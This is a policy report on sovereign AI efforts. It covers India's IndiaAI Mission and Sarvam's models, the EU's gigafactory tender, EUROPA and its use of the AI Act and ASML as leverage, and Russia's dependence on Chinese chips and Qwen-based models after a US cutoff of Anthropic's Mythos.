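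By August the government had approved 237 projects totaling 9.3 million chip-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The full pool of chips could supply that many hours in about ten days. The total seems to leave out the companies developing large models, since Sarvam's allotment alone would buy nearly twice as many hours at Rs 140 an hour.

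India can have idle chips and still lack the computing power for a frontier model. A frontier developer needs a very large number of chips connected in one place, and probably no Indian company could yet pay for such a cluster or find the staff to use it well.

### What the Mission's teams have released

The government received more than 500 proposals for Indian models, according to the Press Information Bureau, and chose 12 teams, which are working on 20 models. The teams keep the intellectual property. Business Today lists the support planned for each team, which adds up to about Rs 2,194 crore, or a fifth of the Mission's budget. BharatGen, a consortium led by the engineering institute IIT Bombay, gets nearly half. These are the five largest allocations:

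| Team | Support (Rs crore) | Models released by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BharatGen | 1,058.52 | PARAM-1, Param2 |
| Sarvam AI | 246.72 | Sarvam 30B, Sarvam 105B |
| ZenteiQ | 206.49 | Dhir 2B, Dhir 5B |
| Gnani AI | 177.27 | A speech-to-speech model |
| Soket AI Labs | 177.08 | EKA-1 |

Sarvam's two models are the most capable of these. The company announced them at the summit and published their weights. It had based an earlier model on one from the French company Mistral, but it trained these two from scratch in India on the Mission's chips. Sarvam 105B has 105 billion parameters but uses only about 10 billion of them for each token, so it takes less computing power to run. Sarvam trained it on 12 trillion tokens, according to the company's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. Pretraining took about 7 × 10^23 operations, by the same rule of thumb as for Abu Dhabi's Falcon 180B and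 counting only the parameters in use. That is a fifth of Falcon's total and less than 1 percent of the threshold in California's frontier AI law.

Sarvam AI compared the larger model with open models of similar size and found it competitive. The model scored 68.3 on Tau2, a test of long tasks that require tools, compared with 65.8 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, it scored 45, while the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air scored 57.6.

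In April, however, *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gave the larger model 18 points on the firm's general index, compared with 23 for GLM-4.5-Air and 33 for gpt-oss-120B, both released the previous summer. The smaller model scored 12, compared with 30 for a Chinese model of similar size. Both Sarvam models often guessed instead of declining to answer.

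On 22 November Sarvam released an improved version of the larger model. It averages 73.9 on eight tests of conversational agents, almost the same as the 74.0 of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Kanchwala's *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*. Flash-Lite is one of Google's cheap, lightweight models, well below its best. Sarvam charges Rs 25 (about 26 cents) per million output tokens, while Google charges 85 cents for Flash-Lite. A compressed version of Sarvam's model fits on a single Nvidia workstation card, so a government office could run it on its own premises.

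BharatGen's models are smaller. PARAM-1 has 2.9 billion parameters and handles Hindi and English, while Param2 has 17 billion and handles English and all 22 of India's official languages, according to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil model. BharatGen has so far received over four times as much support as Sarvam, though it is also expected to build models that work with images and speech.

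### Why Indian languages are the best opening

Indian developers have their best chance of beating foreign ones in Indian languages. To test its models, Sarvam AI translated 110 English prompts into India's 22 official languages, using both native scripts and the Latin letters people use in text messages. Google's Gemini 3 compared the answers of two models at a time, and Sarvam 105B won about 90 percent of its comparisons on average.

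The test probably measures fluency better than knowledge of India, because its prompts were translated from English. Sarvam also depended on American models to run it, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to write the reference answers. BharatGen reports results on different tests, so its models are hard to compare with Sarvam's. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds that India's main developers have not settled on a common test for Indian languages.

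Cost may matter as much as quality. Most foreign models use many more tokens for Indian scripts than for English, which raises the price of every request. Chariot Artificial Intelligence, another of the Mission's teams, released its first models in November and partly solved this problem. Its system represents 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts with 350 shared letters, so a model can apply what it learns in one language to another. OpenAI's system needs up to 2.5 times as many tokens for the same Indian text, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Models using Chariot's system also perform 5 to 8 percent better in Indian languages for the same compute. American developers could copy the idea, but they have less reason to because Indian customers pay so little.

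### The American technology underneath

Sarvam trained its models on more than 4,096 H100s with help from the Indian cloud company Yotta, according to Nvidia. It also used Nvidia's NeMo and Megatron-LM software. Nvidia publishes both, so Sarvam could keep using its copies if Nvidia stopped supporting them. Switching to another maker's chips would be harder. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told Business Today that substitution becomes "slow, costly and operationally risky" once a team builds deeply around Nvidia's software.

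Another analyst, Neil Shah, told Business Today that the US might use software to restrict chips already in Indian data centres, although this could break supply contracts.

An embargo on new chips would be a bigger problem for Sarvam. The company wants to release a model with over a trillion parameters by early 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026). A model roughly ten times as large as Sarvam 105B will need many more chips to train, and still more to serve customers.

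### What India did after the June order

On 11 June, the day before the US order against Anthropic's models, Tata Consultancy Services agreed to train 50,000 of its employees to use Claude. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. The Indian government had also asked for access to Mythos to protect its banks and telecoms networks. India had signed the Pax Silica declaration four months earlier, but the order did not exempt India or any other signatory.

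The government asked NITI Aayog, its policy planning body, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy and recommend how to fill them. The Free Press Journal reported that the findings could lead to a larger IndiaAI Mission or a new programme. NITI Aayog does not appear to have published any recommendations by early December.

Fable 5 came back on 1 July but Mythos 5 did not, so the IT ministry needed another way to look for flaws in critical government software. S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior official, said it was using other AI models that were "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos" (Gupta, 2026, *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*). He also urged departments to spend at least 15 percent of their IT budgets on cybersecurity.

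Krishnan did not explain how the ministry had arrived at 60 to 70 percent or name the models. If they include hosted models from other American companies, Washington could cut off the fallback as it did Mythos. Open-weight models would be safer, though they are several months behind in cybersecurity.

The most ambitious proposal came from Mohandas Pai, an investor and former finance chief of the IT company Infosys. He called for a sovereign AI fund of Rs 50,000 crore (about $5 billion) a year, plus Rs 2 lakh crore (about $21 billion) in credit guarantees for cloud infrastructure and chips. His fund would spend about 24 times as much each year as the Mission, whose budget covers five years. Hemant Mohapatra of the investment firm Lightspeed replied that talent and access to computing power matter more than capital. Part of his argument is supported by the fact that some of the Mission's chips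 are idle. But more capital would help provide the computing power that a frontier model needs.

Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, argued that India should take the much cheaper course of using smaller and open-source models, including Chinese ones, instead of American systems that Washington can switch off. According to Gupta, some Indian companies were soon considering the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Qwen, which they could run on servers in India. Companies that switch may not quickly return to Claude, because they would have to repeat their testing and certification. One consultant warned that Washington might see widespread use of Chinese models as a political signal.

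Since then the government has committed more money to chips than to models. On 15 July the cabinet approved Semicon 2.0, a Rs 1.27 lakh crore semiconductor programme, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). That is 12 times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. Semicon 2.0 pays up to half of chip designers' early costs and 30 percent of the capital costs of companies that make chipmaking equipment. It extends a programme that began in 2021, so the June order was probably not the main reason for it.

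The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in November that his ministry was also finalising a plan for an Indian GPU. An Indian design would make India less dependent on Nvidia, but a foreign factory would probably have to manufacture the chips for years to come.

*Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that, according to officials, the government might ask critical departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely. This change would affect ministries most. The armed forces are already reviewing whether they can use the Mission's models on systems with no internet connection. One official said that some Indian models had reached up to 80 percent of the capacity of leading frontier models, but did not name a benchmark. Sarvam's April results make this hard to believe as a general claim, although the November version is better. A department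 might hardly notice the difference when translating or summarising documents, but it would probably notice at once when looking for software flaws.

### What India can bargain with

India's main leverage is its number of users. American AI companies want those users, and their growth would suffer if India favoured other suppliers. Each Indian customer brings in little revenue, however, because OpenAI charges them less than $5 a month. The companies also cannot promise India access when their own government forbids it. Kapoor and Zutshi wrote after the June order that being a customer does not amount to having control.

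India's engineers give it influence too. Its IT sector has revenues of about $300 billion and employs about six million people, according to the Deccan Chronicle. Companies such as Tata Consultancy Services install and maintain software for clients around the world, so they can help decide which AI models those clients use. But these companies need the best models to compete. If Washington cut off their access for months, their clients could hire firms in countries that still had it, so India would probably suffer sooner than the United States.

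India also has data that American developers would like. Conversations in Tamil or Bengali can teach a model how people use those languages in everyday life, which public text often does not show. India could require foreign companies to store this data in the country or share the benefits of using it. The threat to do so would be more credible if Indian models were good enough to replace foreign ones.

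India's standing among developing countries is harder to turn into leverage. In September 2025 Vaishnaw said the government planned to share some of the Mission's computing power with countries in the Global South, according to Aryan's *Govt picks 8 more startups to build indigenous LLMs, sectoral SLMs*. Sharing idle chips would cost India little and give those countries an alternative to Chinese offers, which Washington would welcome. But most of the chips are American, and the United States might object to some of the users.

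### Autonomy or dependence

Former foreign secretary Nirupama Rao argues that India should aim for "strategic agency", according to *India Urged to Build Strategic AI Agency, Not Just Autonomy* (2026). She means India's ability to shape its own options and make choices that other countries must take seriously. On this view, buying American chips is compatible with independence as long as India has several partners and strong domestic capabilities. Gogia similarly says of Sarvam that new industries usually begin with the most mature tools available, whoever makes them.

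Sarvam's other co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, sees the dependence as more dangerous, and warned in November that foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony" (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026). He has a commercial interest in saying so, since Sarvam sells the alternative. Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani has argued instead that India should become the world's capital of AI use cases, and Vaishnaw describes the government's goal in almost the same words. In *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty*, Aneja (2026) also thinks India should concentrate on making AI useful and managing its dependence, not on building the most advanced model.

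These positions are closer than they sound, because a country can build applications on whatever model is available. They differ most over what happens if the United States cuts off India's access to its AI models and chips. India would keep its 38,000 chips, Sarvam's weights and any Chinese weights it had downloaded, so ministries could still answer citizens in Hindi or Tamil. It would lose Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and could not buy new Nvidia chips. The IT companies that serve foreign clients would suffer most, and they matter far more to the economy than the government's chatbots.

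India has therefore gained autonomy in routine public services but still depends on the United States for the most advanced work. Chinese open-weight models reduce that dependence more than Sarvam's do, because they are more capable and cost India nothing to develop. India's own models matter more for Indian languages and for training engineers who could later build better ones. Whether those engineers can do so depends largely on American export licences, because Sarvam's trillion-parameter model will need chips that India cannot yet make.

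## The European Union pays for its own computing power and models

In the spring of 2026, EU institutions could not use Mythos Preview, the first version of Anthropic's strongest hacking model, although American companies and agencies were already using it to search their software for flaws. The EU has since opened bidding for up to seven very large data centres, called gigafactories, and is supporting European models. So far it has committed little of the money, and most of the chips will be American. But the EU has leverage that India and the Gulf states lack, because the Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines and EU law applies to every developer that sells AI in Europe.

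### The spring without Mythos

Anthropic first gave Mythos mainly to American technology companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and left out most European regulators, according to CSO Online's *EU regulators largely denied access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026). The Miami Herald reported that finance ministers demanded that European banks and companies get access to check their own systems. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, warned in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that selective distribution creates "a bottleneck for access to this power".

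OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission would secure access "if needed" once it could enforce the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, in August.

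The US government also had a say in the decision. In May, White House officials rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to several dozen more organisations, citing security concerns. Commission officials arranged to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask for the model, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic then invited ENISA to join Project Glasswing, but the US order interrupted the process. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation had not yet led to "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

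A week later, the European Commission set out its response in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It conceded that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who can use frontier models. It warned that without its own computing power, models and data infrastructure, Europe would remain a user of systems "that others can suddenly switch off".

The plan includes a "European Blueprint", due by the end of 2026. It will contain advice for developers on how to give European organisations access to models with advanced hacking abilities, and contingency measures in case a company or foreign government withdraws that access. Developers can ignore the Blueprint because it creates no new obligations. The Commission may also buy access jointly with member states. In the longer term, the Commission wants Europe to have its own frontier models, which it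 expects to require hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private sources.

In *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, Sevenard and Cook (2026) treat the contingency measures as evidence that Brussels already expects to be at the mercy of foreign suppliers. That is a lot to infer from a precaution any government might take after June. They want a European fallback good enough for industry, defence and research to keep working through another shutdown, a more modest goal than matching the United States or China.

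### The Tech Sovereignty Package

The Commission published its Tech Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the US order. The Commission reported that month that Europe's five largest cloud providers were all American, according to ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). It warned that this dependence exposed European data to foreign governments and could disrupt services.

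The package's main proposal for AI is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to expand data centre capacity and make Europe less dependent on foreign cloud and AI companies. It would prioritise frontier AI projects and reserve some of the EU's public computing power for them, in addition to what member states provide. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal before it becomes law. The package also contains an open-source software strategy, including support for maintaining and securing components that much of Europe's critical infrastructure uses.

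The Commission was also consulting in July on whether to create a public fund that would buy large stakes in technology companies, in the hope that private investors would follow. Buying stakes suits frontier AI because a developer that may lose money for years cannot easily repay loans. But the fund would also invest in clean energy, biotechnology and possibly defence.

### Seven gigafactories

On 30 July the EU invited bids to build the gigafactories. The EU and its member states would provide up to €10 billion ($11.4 billion), and the Commission hopes for at least €20 billion from private investors, according to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

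EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body, set lower requirements for four of the seven sites in its *Tender Specifications* (2026) than the minimum of 100,000 advanced chips per site reported in the press. It also counts capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's older H100, so a site with newer chips will need far fewer of them.

| Requirement or funding per site | Medium sites (up to 4) | Large sites (up to 3) |
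|---|---|---|
| Minimum capacity at opening | 25,000 H100 equivalents | 40,000 H100 equivalents |
| Minimum capacity after expansion | 75,000 H100 equivalents | 100,000 H100 equivalents |
| Minimum power after expansion | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU funding for first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU funding for expansion | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

If every site is built to the minimum, the seven will open with a total of 220,000 H100 equivalents and expand to 600,000, fewer than the roughly 700,000 at one Amazon site in Indiana. Companies can build larger sites, but the EU will not pay them more for doing so.

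A large gigafactory would still have enough chips to train a very big model. If each H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 100,000 of them would take about a month to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law. But public authorities will have only a share of each site's time. When they want to train a large model, the operator must make its best effort to give them a single block of chips, though it does not have to guarantee one.

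The companies must pay to build each site themselves, at an estimated cost of at least €4 billion to €5 billion, while the EU and member states promise to buy computing time for five years after it opens. The EU will contribute at most 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must at least match its share. This protects taxpayers if a site never opens, but the companies must raise a great deal of money before they receive any public funds.

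Only €1 billion of the EU's money is firm. The other €4 billion depends on the next long-term EU budget, which begins in 2028. Eighteen member states, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, have agreed to buy computing time, but in November some had not yet finished their budget procedures.

In October the Commission extended the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). This is weak evidence that companies weren't interested, because three weeks remained before the original deadline and bidders for large contracts often wait until the end. In November EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that member states could settle their contributions, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence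 Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). It kept the December deadline for large sites. On 16 November, four days after the original deadline, Nokia, Telia, Nscale and two smaller companies announced a Nordic-Baltic bid, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026).

The winners must open their gigafactories within 18 months of signing their contracts, so a company that signs in mid-2027 could open as late as the end of 2028. On 30 November the EU's special envoy for industrial AI strategy said that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). If he is right, a gigafactory that opens at the end of 2028 will be too late to help.

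American companies invest far more. Amazon's capital budget for 2026 is $220 billion. The €30 billion gigafactory programme, spread over several years, equals about eight weeks of that spending, and the €1 billion the EU has firmly committed equals about two days. Amazon's budget covers more than AI, but some purely AI projects are also larger than Europe's. SpaceX plans to spend over $74 billion on two AI campuses in Arizona and Texas, according to *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses* (Sean, 2026). That is more than twice the expected cost of all seven gigafactories, although both campuses still face public votes.

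### American chips and uncertain customers

Critics object that the gigafactories will depend on the United States, whose power over AI they are supposed to reduce. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, notes that their chips will still come from there. The Commission does not dispute this. It allows companies to buy hardware from Europe or "likeminded countries", and has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that the gigafactories can get the chips they need. It also hopes that part of the spending will go to European start-ups.

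These letters may help if chips are scarce, but Nvidia cannot promise that the US government will allow the exports. The EU's membership of Pax Silica does not guarantee chips either. If Washington stopped new exports, a gigafactory that had not yet received its chips might never open.

The bidding rules are stricter about who controls the sites. European entities or citizens must control the company that leads each project, and qualified staff working in the EU must run its critical systems. Operational data must stay in the EU. Each site should also be running European-controlled cloud and AI software within four years of opening. These measures make it harder for a foreign government to obtain data or order a remote shutdown. The rules only encourage the use of European chips, and only where the operators consider them competitive.

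Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that European demand for computing power may be too small at first to support the gigafactories, so operators will need large foreign customers. The rules let American cloud companies reserve capacity and sell services from it without meeting all the sovereignty conditions. Open Future warns that the most likely customers therefore include the companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. It also doubts that European AI will necessarily need such large data centres.

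The Commission responds that big cloud companies can make the sites commercially viable in their early years. Operators must have a plan, with dates, for attracting more European customers, and must screen all users, including those who rent through an American company. Renting to big cloud companies is a sensible way to finance an expensive building, but once a site is full, its owner will have little reason to replace a reliable American customer with a European start-up. India's experience shows that start-ups do not always appear when a government offers cheap chips. European operators will also have higher costs, because electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, according to the Commission's June report.

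### EUROPA and Mistral

The EU is also supporting a model directly. In February 2026 the Commission opened a competition called the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, and in June it chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. EUROPA will build an open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026).

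The prize is the use of up to 2.5 percent of the capacity of the EU's public supercomputers for one year, according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026). That could be enough to train a large model once. If EUROPA's model has 400 billion parameters and, like Sarvam's larger model, uses a tenth of them for each token and trains on 12 trillion tokens, pretraining would take about 3 × 10^24 operations. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could perform them in roughly three months.

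This would be only about 3 percent of California's threshold, yet the Commission wants the model to outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks. It associates 400 billion parameters with the world's most advanced AI, but a model's size is a poor guide to its quality. EUROPA has a better chance of leading in Europe's smaller languages, for much the same reasons that Sarvam can compete in Indian ones. The US government also couldn't cut off access to its weights once they were published.

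France's Mistral is the EU's closest equivalent to a frontier developer. It makes the chatbot Le Chat and runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres at its Paris campus, but it has not kept pace with OpenAI or China's DeepSeek, according to ABC News. In September 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and became its largest shareholder. Mistral's foreign partners include Nvidia and Abu Dhabi's MGX, which is a partner in the data centre campus.

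Mistral already has customers and its own infrastructure, so it can keep improving its models without waiting for the gigafactories. But it still needs American chips, and a foreign company could buy it, as Google bought DeepMind. ASML's stake gives Mistral a large European shareholder with its own reasons to want European AI to succeed, but it does not guarantee that Mistral will stay independent.

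### A laboratory for new kinds of AI

On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The initiative will create a non-profit, the European Future AI Lab, with more than €1 billion in initial funding. The lab should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

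Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Governments will contribute time on public computers. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French press report, puts that time at 100 million GPU-hours a year. If that is right, the lab will have the use of about 11,400 GPUs around the clock, which is a lot for academic research but little compared with American developers' clusters.

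According to Le Fil IA, the lab will go beyond copying today's chatbots and study new AI architectures, such as models of the physical world. In July the Commission described plans with France and Germany for a "European Frontier AI Initiative" that would make research bets, attract talent and help researchers start companies. The new project appears to be the same initiative, with more members and a more modest name.

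Research into new methods is a reasonable choice for countries that cannot outspend the leaders, because a better architecture could make the American lead in data centres less important. But the lab's research will be open, so American and Chinese companies could adopt a successful idea immediately and train larger models with it than Europe could. Europe would benefit most if the researchers stayed and started companies there, which depends partly on whether investors will pay for the computing power those companies need. A model built jointly by many middle powers would be a much larger project than this laboratory.

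### ASML's monopoly as leverage

The EU's strongest position in the supply chain comes from ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The Dutch government controls their export, so it could in principle stop deliveries until the US government restored access to a model or allowed more chips to reach Europe.

The threat would work slowly, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they have, although they would struggle to expand production. They also rely on ASML for spare parts and maintenance, so withdrawing those would hurt them sooner. Taiwanese and South Korean manufacturers that had no part in the dispute would suffer first. Nvidia, the American AI developers and the gigafactories would then face a shortage of chips.

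Washington could also retaliate by cutting off American parts for the machines, such as the light sources that ASML makes in San Diego. Much of the harm would fall on the Netherlands, which might not accept that risk to get an EU agency access to an American model. So far, Dutch controls have mostly supported American policy. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, a sale that Washington strongly opposed.

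Sevenard and Cook argue that Europe will lack leverage because any obvious retaliation would be self-defeating. ASML's monopoly is a partial exception, since the United States cannot replace the company for many years. A complete embargo would be self-defeating, as they argue, because it would damage Europe's own supply of chips. The monopoly is more useful in ordinary negotiations, where European governments could, for example, ask for a guaranteed supply of AI chips in return for continued cooperation on export controls against China.

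### The AI Act as leverage

The AI Act applies to developers that offer their models in the EU, wherever they are based. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping hackers attack critical infrastructure. These are risks from a model's high-impact capabilities that could significantly affect the EU market, either because many people use the model or because it could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

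The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information about a model, request access to evaluate it and require the developer to reduce the model's risks. If the developer does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

These powers are better suited to keeping a dangerous model out of Europe than to bringing a useful one in. The Commission might obtain access to Mythos to assess its risks, but that would not give a European bank the right to use the model to search its own software. A developer could also decide not to offer a model in Europe, and the threat of a ban puts little pressure on a company that is already withholding it. Recalling an open-weight model would achieve little.

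A developer would also have to break one government's rules if Washington barred foreigners from a model while Brussels demanded access to it. In June Anthropic obeyed Washington. ENISA began testing Mythos the month after the Commission gained its new powers, but Anthropic had offered ENISA access in June, so the powers may have made little difference.

The Act could do more to help the EU learn what frontier models can do. Under the code of practice that accompanies it, developers of the most advanced models arrange evaluations by qualified outsiders and give the reports to the Commission's AI Office. These reports could also help check compliance with a safety agreement between the United States and China. But the Commission acknowledges that most leading evaluators are based outside the EU. It plans to support a European evaluation centre in 2027. Until then it will depend heavily on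 foreign expertise, including that of Britain's AI Security Institute.

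## Russia turns to Chinese chips and models

Western sanctions bar Russia from buying the American chips that the European Union, India and the Gulf states all want. Its developers therefore build mostly on Chinese open-weight models, and its largest bank has asked for Chinese chips to run its own models. But Russia has experienced state hackers, a wartime drone industry and a nuclear arsenal about as large as America's, so it may be able to disrupt an AI agreement between the United States and China even though it cannot compete with either in AI.

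### The claim to be one of three

In July 2026 Sergey Boyarsky, who heads the information policy committee in Russia's lower house of parliament, named China, the United States and Russia as the three countries in the AI race. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) treats this as an illusion. Even Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that develops Russia's GigaChat model, was more modest when it told Reuters in November 2025 that Russia was one of seven countries with home-grown AI, according to ThePrint. Boyarsky's count is wrong on any definition, because France, India and the UAE have also trained models from scratch, and Russia has no better claim than they do to a frontier developer.

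The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad* reports that Russia came 28th out of 36 countries in Stanford's AI ranking for 2024, which covers research, talent, investment, infrastructure and policy. Russia is also weak in computing power. bne IntelliNews puts the combined capacity of all Russian data centres at 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, while xAI's campus near Memphis already runs at 1.3 gigawatts. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* puts the Russian total at 2.6 gigawatts, but on either estimate most Russian data centres do ordinary computing rather than AI. Russian companies together have $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware, less than 1 percent of what four American companies plan to invest in 2026.

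Russia's government has a low target for national computing capacity, which it wants to raise from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second. Roughly 1,000 Nvidia H100s can do that at the low precision suited to AI, or 15,000 at the high precision used in science. India's public pool already has about 38,000 AI chips.

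Estimates of how far behind Russia is vary widely. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said in September that Russian models trailed Chinese ones by about six months and would probably continue to, according to Govorit Moskva. Anton Frolov, who runs the bank's generative AI work, told Vesti in October that the gap with the best American models was about 12 months. Both blamed a shortage of computing power. Sberbank sells GigaChat, so it has a reason to favour low estimates. In December 2025, a state-linked centre at Moscow's Higher School of Economics put the lag at three to five years, according to Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*.

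### The search for chips

Russia had two designers of advanced processors before the war, MCST and Baikal Electronics, but TSMC made their chips in Taiwan. TSMC stopped deliveries after the invasion, and more than 300,000 Baikal processors were stranded in Taiwan, according to The Russia Program. The Russian government then turned to the Chinese manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong, which refused because they feared American sanctions. By 2030, Russia hopes to master 28-nanometre production, a technology that dates from 2011. Baikal's first AI chips are due around 2029 or 2030.

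Smuggling has filled part of the gap. In December 2025 the Russian company Delta Computers unveiled what it called the country's most powerful AI platform. Its datasheet lists Intel processors and up to 20 Nvidia H200s, according to Sokolov, although US rules ban the sale of both to Russia. The datasheet does not show how many H200s Delta could get. Russia's imports of AI-related chips in 2024 were 84 percent below their pre-war level, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by the Atlantic Council, though that figure leaves out some shipments through third countries. Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, found that grey-market imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026.

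In May 2026 Gref travelled to China during a visit by President Putin and told Russian television that he hoped to use Chinese chips for GigaChat, but he did not say which ones. Bryanski (2026) reports in *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia's GigaChat AI model* that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were rushing to order Huawei's Ascend 950, the most advanced Chinese chip. Huawei has little reason to serve a Russian bank before its biggest customers at home, and the Ascend 950 is still weaker than the H200s in Delta's datasheet. A person with knowledge of Gref's talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive, according to AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026).

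More chips alone would not solve the problem, because utilities in the Moscow region are refusing to connect new data centres. Ukrainian drones also struck Russian data centres and supercomputers in 2026, and Putin then signed a decree that lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree.

Kazakhstan is an obvious place where Russian companies could rent American chips. President Tokayev told Putin in November that Sberbank and Yandex, Russia's main internet company, were welcome there. A month earlier, the Kazakh company Freedom Holding had announced a large order for Nvidia's newest chips. Neither Russian company has said it will move work to Kazakhstan. Sberbank is under US sanctions, and a Kazakh firm that rented American chips to it would endanger the export licences Kazakhstan needs for its data centres at Ekibastuz.

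### Russian models on Chinese foundations

Novaya Gazeta Europe tested five well-known Russian models and concluded that all except GigaChat were built on Alibaba's Qwen. The other four were Yandex's Alice AI, T-Bank's T-Pro, Cotype from the phone company MTS, and BerryLM from the online retailer Wildberries. The newspaper traced T-Pro 2.0 to Qwen3-32B and Cotype to Qwen-2.5-32B.

Yandex says in its documentation that it started Alice AI from the weights of a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, instead of the random weights used when training from scratch. This made a full training cycle about ten times faster. T-Bank continued training Qwen on Russian text, books, code and its own data. According to The Russia Program, T-Bank says that building on existing models saves up to 90 percent of the cost. Building on existing models is sensible for a company with few chips, but it leaves Russia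 with fewer engineers who have trained a large model from scratch.

GigaChat relies less on Chinese work. Sberbank's paper *GigaChat Family* (2025) describes models "created from scratch", with a tokenizer designed for Russian. They use a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which only part of the model processes each token. The code Sberbank published with an early version, ai-sage's *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct*, includes files named after DeepSeek, and the developers have said DeepSeek's V3 model inspired the later GigaChat. Sberbank appears to have borrowed a published design and done the training itself, which takes far more skill and computing power than adapting Qwen.

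The results are respectable but not close to the frontier. According to Sberbank's documentation, the base model of *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, released in July 2026, scored 85.3 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, up from 79.9 for the previous version. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which is two-thirds the size of Sberbank's model, scored 88.7, and a DeepSeek model from September 2025 scored 87.5. On this test, at least, Sberbank was more than six months behind DeepSeek. Sberbank released newer versions of GigaChat on 26 November.

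Russia's AI law, which took effect on 1 September, allows both methods. A "sovereign" model must stay under a Russian developer's control throughout its life, and the developer must be able to reproduce it completely. A "national" model may contain foreign components with open licences. Both kinds must run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia and comply with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Natalya Kasperskaya, who runs the software company InfoWatch, says that the law cements the monopoly of Sberbank and Yandex.

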